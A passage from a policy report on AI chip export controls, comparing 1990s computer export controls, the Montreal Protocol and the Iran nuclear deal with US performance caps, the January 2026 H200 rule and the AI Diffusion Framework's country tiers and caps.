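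AI chips are even easier to combine in this way, because their makers design them to work in clusters. A performance cap makes a cluster more expensive and less efficient, but only a cap on total computing power, like the Framework's, limits the cluster's size.

### Notification, inspection and the missing penalty

In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months. So when the licence ceiling rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February.

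Congress also required officials to visit every such computer after delivery. Officials could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not how it was being used. Staff at the nuclear laboratories thought users could easily hide what a computer was doing, and checking would have taken costly work by experts. China allowed no visits until 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers too old to need control, and that Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced machines.

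In the best-known breach, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained IBM computers without the required licences. GAO counted 17 computers, while McLoughlin and Fergusson counted 16. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of talks it settled for moving them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Chinese military research institute in Changsha also acquired a Sun Microsystems computer, which went back to the United States in November 1997. The US government punished a seller and tried to recover the machines, but it didn't lower either country's ceiling.

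The Cox Committee, a congressional committee that investigated transfers of technology to China, proposed a partial supply penalty with a deadline. It wanted China to accept inspections without notice by 30 September 1999. If China did not, the committee recommended that the United States lower the performance level of the computers China could buy, deny licences, or take other measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*.

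The Clinton administration answered that no country would agree to inspections without notice. Congress told the president to seek a better inspection agreement, and in February 2000 China's ceiling rose to 20,000 MTOPS along with everyone else's in tier 3, so the case doesn't show whether the threat would have worked. A milder version would have been to leave China at 7,000 MTOPS while raising the rest of tier 3 to 190,000. China's ceiling would then have fallen to about 4% of the other countries' without any formal reduction, though clusters and resale would have weakened the penalty.

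It is also unclear how much the controls delayed foreign weapons programmes, because the government never measured it. A 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". Goodman and colleagues saw some value in making rivals spend more money and time on computers they would eventually get anyway. That seems plausible, and China's best confirmed machines were well behind American ones, but GAO found no analysis showing how much this lag mattered.

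### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

The Montreal Protocol limits each member's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The limits tighten on a timetable, and industrial countries had to stop most production and use of CFCs by January 1996.

Any member can report a suspected breach by another, or report itself. A committee of members examines the case and makes recommendations, and the meeting of all members decides. The United Nations Environment Programme's draft *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991) gives three responses. Members can offer assistance, such as money, training and technology, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights and privileges under the treaty. The members adopted the list in 1992.

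Russia's case began with a joint statement in which Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine said that they might not meet their obligations. The head of the Russian government followed with an official message on 26 May 1995. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* records that the committee treated the joint statement as a self-report. At their meeting that December, the members made foreign aid possible but also asked Russia for more information and restricted its exports of the chemicals.

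In a follow-up decision, the members found Russia in breach for 1996. They noted its "considerable progress" and kept aid payments conditional, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. In a later decision, they agreed to treat Russia like a member in good standing and continue the aid as long as it met its commitments on schedule and reported falling imports and consumption each year. They cautioned that if it fell behind, they would consider the third response on the list, which could include cutting off its supply of the chemicals. Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000 with money from donor governments, and the members never suspended its rights.

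This result was better than that of the computer controls, but the cause is uncertain. Russian industry shrank sharply in the 1990s, which would have reduced demand for CFCs regardless of the treaty. Aid probably mattered more than the threat of suspension, since Russia had admitted the problem and lacked the money to fix it.

The aid is the part most like chip supply, because Russia received it over several years and could lose future payments if it stopped making progress, much as a chip buyer could lose future deliveries. The members also set out what Russia had to do to keep its standing, so each year's report gave them a reason to continue or withhold support.

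The comparison is weaker for deliberate tampering. A buyer who disables safeguards to gain an advantage won't usually report it, and more technical help won't remove the motive. Assistance and a caution make more sense when a data centre has lost its records or installed a faulty sensor. The final threat also differs from a cut in chip supply, because denying Russia CFCs would have directly served the treaty's purpose of ending their use, whereas a chip supplier usually wants to keep selling.

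### The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, and nuclear weapons usually need about 90%. The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) let Iran keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment, enriched to no more than 3.67%. It also limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. International inspectors checked that Iran kept to these limits, and Iran received sanctions relief in return.

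Any participant that suspected a breach could start a dispute procedure. If talks failed, it could stop carrying out its commitments. It could also notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance", a phrase that, as the Washington Institute points out, had no precise definition. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, seven earlier resolutions would come back into force, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020).

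Under this arrangement, called snapback, the Council had to vote to keep sanctions on Iran from returning. A single permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing that measure, as the Stimson Center's *An acute power imbalance helped doom the Iran nuclear deal* explains. Normally, Russia or China could have used a veto to block new sanctions.

Critics of the Iran nuclear agreement thought that other governments would not destroy the whole agreement over a small breach, so Iran could cheat a little at a time. Sanction Law (2024) called this criticism "dead-wrong" because the text allowed a participant to suspend its commitments in whole or in part. Brookings' *Countering misconceptions about sanctions snapback* suggested that the United States could, for example, punish a breach by restoring sanctions on a single Iranian entity. If Iran then abandoned the agreement, Iran would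 probably get the blame internationally.

Smaller penalties were legally possible, as the defenders said. But the agreement didn't match penalties to particular breaches, and snapback restored all the UN sanctions by default. Iran had also stated in the agreement that it might stop complying if sanctions returned even in part, so a government considering a small penalty still had to worry that Iran would abandon the agreement.

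Later events were not a clean test of the argument. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them in stages. By 2020 it had exceeded the limits on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, enrichment levels and advanced centrifuges, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It had also resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site. In 2021 it began enriching some uranium to 60%.

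Iran argued that the agreement entitled it to do this because the United States had broken its commitments. An article in Iran Daily described the steps as "gradual, reversible, and corrective". On that account, Iran was using its own escalating penalties to regain sanctions relief. The American sanctions remained, however, and each step gave the European governments another reason to distrust Iran.

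Those governments moved slowly. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Security Council. The United States tried to trigger snapback later that year, but most Council members said it had lost the right to do so when it left the agreement. The three European governments triggered it in August 2025, with the mechanism due to expire on 18 October, and the UN sanctions returned in September. NIAC's *Snapback Sanctions* objected that the United States and Israel had bombed Iran by then.

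Six years passed between Iran's first breaches and the main formal penalty. That fits the critics' prediction, but the delay had other causes. The European governments wanted to revive the agreement, and they struggled to justify punishing Iran while the United States was denying it the promised benefits. The penalty had also lost much of its force. J Street's *What Are “Snapback Sanctions” and What Comes Next?* (2025), published by an American advocacy group that supports diplomacy, predicted that the return of UN sanctions would have limited practical effect. Iran had been under much heavier American sanctions since 2018, so it had less to lose from a breach than the agreement's negotiators had intended.

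The uranium limits resemble chip controls quite closely, since the 300-kilogram limit was a stock cap and the enrichment limit worked rather like a performance cap. The penalties are much less similar. Iran made its own enriched uranium, so other countries could punish it only by restricting other trade, which required many governments and companies to take part. A chip supplier can withhold the controlled good itself, and can withhold a fifth of a delivery as easily as all of it. It could also announce the size of each cut in advance, which the Iran agreement did not do. But cutting deliveries to a compliant buyer over an unrelated dispute would weaken deterrence, just as a mistaken finding of a violation does.

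## How do caps on chip performance work?

Unlike the limits on computer performance in the 1990s, which only rose, the limits on AI chips for China have moved in both directions. The United States introduced them in October 2022, tightened them in October 2023 and April 2025, and relaxed them in July 2025 and January 2026. Nvidia responded to the 2022 and 2023 rules by designing chips that fell just below the limits.

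### The October 2022 test

Under the first test, a chip needed a licence for China if it had computing power of at least 4,800 on the scale that BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Link speed matters because the chips in a training cluster each do part of the work and must constantly share their results.

A maker could avoid the licence if its chip fell short on either condition. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. The company reduced the links to 400 GB/s, kept the computing power the same, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. Chinese buyers could get any quantity of the H800, which had more than three times the threshold for computing power.

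| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Until 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | No |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | No |

Capping the speed of the links between chips slows training, but not by a great deal. Suppose an H100 spends 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 waiting for data from other chips in the same server. If a cap cuts the link speed to 400 GB/s, the wait rises to 45 milliseconds. The step then takes 125 milliseconds instead of 100, so the buyer needs about 25% more chips to finish training in the same time.

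Engineers can reduce the loss by having the chip calculate while it waits. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its 2024 technical report, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15%, to manage communication. MeriTalk reported that the chair of the US House Select Committee on China later told the Commerce Department that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. If so, Nvidia, which had a commercial reason to help its customer, helped DeepSeek recover some of the performance that the cap had taken away.

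### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the test, which ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800. The new test used TPP and a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

The area includes only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors found in advanced chips, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap, older circuitry.

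The strictest category covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 shows why BIS wanted the second condition. It has an area of 814 square millimetres and so a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could combine the four in one server. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so it would still need a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of 1,580 each, and the buyer would have to package and connect all ten.

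A less restricted category covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could ship these to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object.

The density limits also make slow chips expensive to produce. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can escape both categories only if its density is below 3.2. This requires an area of about 750 square millimetres, when the most that chip factories can print in one piece is about 860. The maker therefore uses nearly as much silicon as for an H100 and gets less than a sixth of the computing power.

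### The H20

Nvidia accepted that tradeoff with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The 2023 test did not measure memory bandwidth or link speed, so Nvidia kept both high. The H20 has 15% of an H100's computing power, but it moves data in and out of memory about a fifth faster.

Memory bandwidth matters most during inference, when a finished model is answering users. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them in 17.5 milliseconds and so generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds and can generate up to 48 tokens a second, while most of its extra computing power sits idle.

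That advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them. In this example, the H20 runs out of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Long conversations restore some of the advantage, since the chip must also read its stored notes on each one. Training applies each weight to a lot of data at once, so the H20 is usually about 6.7 times slower there.

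Training and inference overlap, however. Developers train "reasoning" models partly by having them write out many attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones, and writing the attempts is inference. *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) called H20s instrumental to R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, but DeepSeek reported using H800s.

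In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which closed the gap in the 2023 test. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the Commerce Department decided to let sales resume. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reported that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, objected that export controls should keep China's military from "leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware".

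The April restriction shows that a supplier can impose a performance cap in days, and that a cap imposed that quickly can cost the supplier's own industry billions. However, the government did not present the restriction as punishment for a breach, and Chinese buyers could not have avoided it by behaving better.

### Buying more of a slower chip

Since none of these limits applied to numbers, a buyer that wanted the computing power of one H100 could use about 6.7 H20s instead.

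The extra chips need more electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an H20 up to 400, so the 6.7 H20s needed to match one H100 draw about 2,700 watts, nearly four times as much. To match 10,000 H100s, a data centre would need about 67,000 H20s, and the chips alone would draw 27 megawatts instead of 7. The additional servers, cooling and buildings would also add to the cost.

Networking is the other large expense. In the simplest method of training, every chip holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, then exchanges corrections with the rest. Each chip sends roughly the same amount of data regardless of how many chips there are, so total traffic grows with the number of chips. The buyer needs 6.7 times as many connections, and probably more layers of switches to link them. Using more chips also leads to more frequent breakdowns. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model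 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. With 6.7 times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, it would have stopped about every 28 minutes.

Huawei has built such a system, the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. The competing Nvidia system joins 72 much faster chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's and drew 3.9 times the electricity. That is about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Huawei's system also needed nearly 7,000 optical transceivers to connect its chips.

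Inference is easier than training to spread over slow chips, because a small group of them can serve one set of users without communicating with the others. A performance cap therefore limits very large training runs more than it limits everyday use of AI.

A penalty that caps chip performance but not the number of chips works like a surcharge. Suppose a supplier punishes a buyer by replacing its 50,000 H200s with H20s. If the buyer can order unlimited H20s, it can carry out its plans by paying for more chips, power and networking, which a country with abundant electricity may find tolerable. If it is still limited to 50,000 chips, its new computing power falls to about 7,500 H100-equivalents.

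### The January 2026 rule

The rule of 15 January 2026 allowed far better chips but limited their volume. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 set in 2023. The H200 is under both limits with some room to spare, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit.

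If the exporter leaves out the required certifications, BIS goes back to presuming denial. Meeting every condition does not guarantee a licence, so officials could punish a buyer by refusing its next application without changing the rule.

The volume limit is cumulative. The Bureau of Industry and Security compares a chip model's exports to China and Macau with the total that American customers have received since the model first went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. The rule's introduction measures the limit by product shipped, while the binding text uses total TPP. For a single model with fixed specifications, both measures give the same limit.

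This limit makes it hard to repeat the H20, because a chip designed only for China would have no American sales and its export limit would therefore be zero. BIS also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and the exporter must explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. But the limit applies to each model separately, so it is not a country cap. China could have half as many H200s as the United States and half as many MI325Xs, with no ceiling on the total.

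The supply certifications require exporters to show that making chips for China will not take up manufacturing capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. This is difficult to prove because a factory with spare capacity today may have none in six months.

The laboratory that tests samples from each shipment measures computing power, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time for any reason, and an exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it names another. BIS could use this power to delay deliveries, though this would affect all of the exporter's Chinese customers, including those that had done nothing wrong.

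Other conditions apply after delivery. A company that rents out the chips must promise not to pass on model weights trained on them to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The easier review applies only to chips used inside China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a data centre in another country, the presumption of denial still applies. The November 2026 rule on remote access apparently did not change the January policy, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list it among the changes.

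The 25% charge on these sales is separate from the BIS rule. In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the fee became an import tariff. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, and case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country before they can go to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that a proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25% duty on such chips as they arrive.

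### What reached China in 2026

Few H200s reached China in the first half of the year. The Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any by May. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

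Beijing was itself rationing H200s. From the beginning, officials had considered limiting imports and making companies show they were also buying Chinese chips, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described in December 2025. By July, officials were telling companies they could have limited numbers for training and should favour Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

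On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter and that its interim chief executive gave no reason for the halt.

The sales figure looks too low for 600,000 stored chips. Based on CNA's prices, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost more than $22 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

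Chinese companies wanted more than they were getting. By the end of October, an H200 server cost about $900,000 on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a slower product that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion. If each card had the TPP of an H20, the order would equal about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or nine times the Framework's standard ceiling for a country.

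A threat to withhold chips puts pressure on a buyer only if the buyer expects to receive them. In this case, Chinese companies wanted H200s, while their government wanted them to depend less on American technology. A cut in H200 supply would have hurt ByteDance, but officials trying to build up Huawei might have welcomed it. A supplier that wants to influence the Chinese government therefore can't assume that the government will see a loss to Chinese companies as its own.

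Safeguards can also lower demand. The Chinese government reportedly worried that H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through American territory on their way to China. A governed chip with built-in monitoring would presumably raise more suspicion.

### A ceiling that follows Chinese production

The January rule set numerical ceilings, but officials have also described the policy by comparison with American products, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip. Under that approach, the permitted chip improves whenever Nvidia's best one does, even if Chinese factories make no progress. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) instead proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which American companies could sell China only chips marginally better than the best it makes at commercial scale.

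BIS would set the threshold each year from an intelligence assessment, using TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. The letter also proposed capping China's total computing power, counting chips that China makes itself, at 10% of that of the United States. Moolenaar wanted this limit to prevent "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the SCALE Act, in April 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), the bill would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of those an adversary already makes in meaningful quantities, which could mean enough to meet 25% of its annual demand. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any export that would take the adversary's AI hardware above 5% of the American total.

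Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly has a TPP of about 12,500 and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 GB/s. If it met the production test, the ceilings would be a TPP of about 13,700 and a bandwidth of about 3,500 GB/s. The H200 would exceed both. The H20 would be well under the TPP ceiling but over the bandwidth ceiling, so a bill that allows chips slightly better than China's own could be stricter than the policy of July 2025.

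The main argument for the proposal is that American chipmakers would keep their Chinese customers without giving China a capability it could not get otherwise. Moolenaar argued that selling even moderately better chips would directly undermine American AI developers and cloud companies, which compete with the Chinese firms that would use those chips. Exporters would also have a published standard, instead of having to guess the outcome of the next negotiation.

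Supporters of H200 sales also want to keep China dependent, but they think selling the chips helps do that. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware, officials also seem to have thought that access to good American chips would slow China's effort to replace them. A chip only 10% better than Huawei's gives a Chinese company much less reason to stay with Nvidia, though Nvidia's software and Huawei's limited output would still give it some. Beijing held back even the H200 in 2026, which weakens the supporters' argument.

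The threshold would also be hard to measure. If Huawei's best chip met 26% of Chinese demand, it would set the ceiling, but at 24% an older and slower chip might set it, and the permitted exports would immediately get worse. An estimate of demand can easily be wrong by more than that difference. China could influence the result by exaggerating its output to get better American chips, or by hiding it to protect Huawei from competition.

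As Chinese industry grew, better Chinese chips would raise the limit on quality, but higher output would use up more of the 5% allowance. In his letter, Moolenaar put Huawei's production at no more than 200,000 chips in 2025 and American deployment at about 14 million. If all these chips were equal and there were no older ones, 5% would be 700,000, leaving room for 500,000 imports. Once China made 700,000 itself, imports would stop, regardless of how it had behaved.

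If the permitted chips are at most 10% better than the buyer's own, a supplier can't punish tampering much by lowering the performance cap. It has to cut the number of chips instead. That threat would be strongest while the buyer's factories could meet only a quarter of its demand, and would weaken as those factories expanded.

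## How did the January 2025 framework divide chips among countries?

To cut a country's chip supply, a supplier must first decide which chips count towards that country's total. For example, chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia could count as Malaysian, American or neither. The AI Diffusion Framework set detailed rules for such cases. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. In May BIS told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

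### What BIS wanted from the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly wanted to prevent diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to an unapproved one, and to keep the largest training clusters in places it trusted. Its earlier controls had concentrated on China and other countries of concern, where it thought even a few chips could help the armed forces. The Framework extended controls to large sales to all other countries. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where exporters needed no licence.

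Only large clusters can train the most advanced models, so BIS reasoned that it could restrict large quantities of chips and leave small orders mostly alone. If the largest clusters spread abroad in stages, there would also be time to study the risks of each generation of models before it became widespread.

The Framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would deny licences by default for most buyers outside a small group of allies. Developers could still sell access to these models over the internet.

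BIS also had reasons to allow chip exports. It expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and it thought American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". A strict ban would have defeated these aims, so BIS made the permitted quantity depend on the destination and on the precautions the buyer accepted.

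### A licence requirement for every country

Earlier rules required a licence to send the best chips to certain groups of countries, and to companies from arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated. The Framework required a licence for every destination but exempted many buyers.

BIS could attach conditions to an exemption from the licence requirement. A German company, for example, could buy chips without a licence only after signing a certification that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group of close allies, or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models. Once the company's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certification to BIS.

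The requirement applied to the strictest category of chips under the 2023 rule, which includes the H100. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the fastest gaming cards, unless the buyer was in or from a country under an arms embargo. It also exempted chips that private companies were storing or building into other products. A server factory could therefore import thousands of chips without using any of its country's cap, but it had to record how many came in and went out.

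### The three tiers

BIS didn't number its groups of countries, but lawyers and analysts soon called them Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

Tier 1 contained the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose allies where the government had measures against diversion and local companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies.

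Tier 3 consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) lists 23 besides Macau, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and EU member Cyprus. BIS continued to presume that it would deny license applications for exports to these countries.

Every other country was in Tier 2. Harithas (2025) pointed out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states were also in Tier 2, despite their strong support for American security policy. The law firm Gibson Dunn thought the common factor was that Washington did not believe these governments had strong enough controls on advanced chips. The new grouping was more favourable to India and Israel than the computer controls of the 1990s, which had put them in the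 same tier as China.

The location of a company's headquarters mattered as well as that of its data centre. BIS treated the German subsidiary of a Chinese company as a Tier 3 buyer. An Indian company with a data centre in Germany couldn't use the Tier 1 exemption, so its supplier needed a licence. One paragraph of the rule presumed approval for any export to a Tier 1 country, but another applied the caps to any buyer with its headquarters in a Tier 2 country such as India. It is unclear which paragraph would have prevailed, or whether the chips would have counted against India's cap.

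### The country cap

Every Tier 2 country had the same cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, so a small country's cap was as large as India's.

BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap. It planned to add up the computing power in the licences it granted and publish each country's running total on its website. Every application had to include a purchase order for a definite quantity, although the order could depend on approval. Licences would normally last one year instead of the usual four. The purchase order requirement and the shorter term presumably made it harder for a buyer to reserve part of a cap that it might never use.

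Exporters applied to BIS, and the rule gave the host government no way to choose among them. A foreign company could use up most of a country's cap before the government had ordered any chips itself.

When a country reached its cap, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial". Gibson Dunn described this as a "presumption of denial", which is milder because an applicant can try to overcome a presumption. Read literally, the rule was stricter towards a Tier 2 country that had reached its cap than towards China, though the Tier 2 country could still receive chips through the exemptions and through approved companies. Harithas concluded that a country that used up its cap in 2025 or 2026 would get no more licensed chips until after 2027. This is right except that the country could also replace chips that had broken down or left the country.

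The Bureau of Industry and Security set no caps for later years but promised to review the caps annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

### Small orders

Each buyer could receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exemption, and these chips didn't count against the country's cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

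Several conditions stopped a large buyer from splitting one big order into many small ones. The limit applied to the buyer's total purchases from all sellers. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so all of a parent's subsidiaries shared one allowance. The buyer had to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, and it had to buy directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor. The exporter had to notify BIS before shipping about 200 H100s or more.

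The parent-company definition is awkward for public bodies. If a government owns all of a country's universities, it might count as their ultimate parent, and the universities would then have to share 1,700 chips a year.

### A larger cap for cooperative governments

A Tier 2 government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to double the standard cap. The White House said these assurances would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. An exporter that wanted to sell above the standard cap could name officials in the buyer's country for the US government to contact.

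BIS was to list, in an annex to the export regulations, the countries that had given assurances. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list was still empty in late July 2025. BIS had stopped enforcing the rule by then, so the empty list isn't good evidence that governments disliked the offer.

### National validated end users

The first company route, "national validated end user" status, was open to data-centre companies from anywhere outside Tier 3. Approval covered one named country, where the company's own ceiling replaced the country cap. To operate in a second country, the company had to apply again.

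| Period | Ceiling per company in each country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These were also stock caps, so the 2027 figure includes everything the company had installed there since approval. During 2026 the cap rose by 791.25 million TPP each quarter. One approved company could therefore add slightly more computing power in three months than all the unapproved licence applicants in the same country could receive in three years. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own cap.

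BIS partly intended the gap to be this large. It wrote that the country caps would limit diversion and encourage companies to meet the conditions for approval. For a company that wanted a very large data centre, the country cap was mainly a reason to apply for that approval.

The four departments that review licences would also review each application. The company had to list its current and potential customers and show how it would verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips exchanged messages with secure servers nearby. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away.

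The rule is unclear about whether the host government also had to make commitments. In one part, BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the government before approving a company. In another, it made companies from outside Tier 1 eligible only if the host government had an arrangement with the U.S. government. On the stricter reading, a government's refusal to cooperate would have made its own companies ineligible for this route.

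### Universal validated end users

Companies from Tier 1 could apply for a broader status, "universal validated end user", which let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 under a single approval. BIS intended to decide on complete applications within 30 days, where appropriate. Approved companies had to give 180 days' notice before receiving chips at a new data centre and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

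In place of a fixed ceiling, each company had limits on the location of its computing power:

- An American company had to keep at least 50% in the United States.
- Every company had to keep at least 75% in Tier 1.
- No company could put more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

The percentages applied to all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. An American company with a million H100-equivalents could put up to 250,000 of them (25%) in Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 (7%) in a single country. It would need at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full allowance, because three at 7% each would hold only 21%.

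A company could raise these limits by building more at home. For each extra chip it placed in a country where it had reached the 7% limit, it had to add about 13 elsewhere. A host country's limits under this route therefore depended on the growth of foreign companies, and the country's own conduct did not change the percentages. According to Gibson Dunn, US export rules had never contained a location requirement of this kind.

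The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips for either kind of approved company did not count against a country's cap. Any other company's licensed chips counted against the cap of the country where it installed them.

### Security conditions

Both kinds of approved company had to follow guidelines. Harithas counted 19 requirements in them, though the last numbered paragraph deals with penalties.

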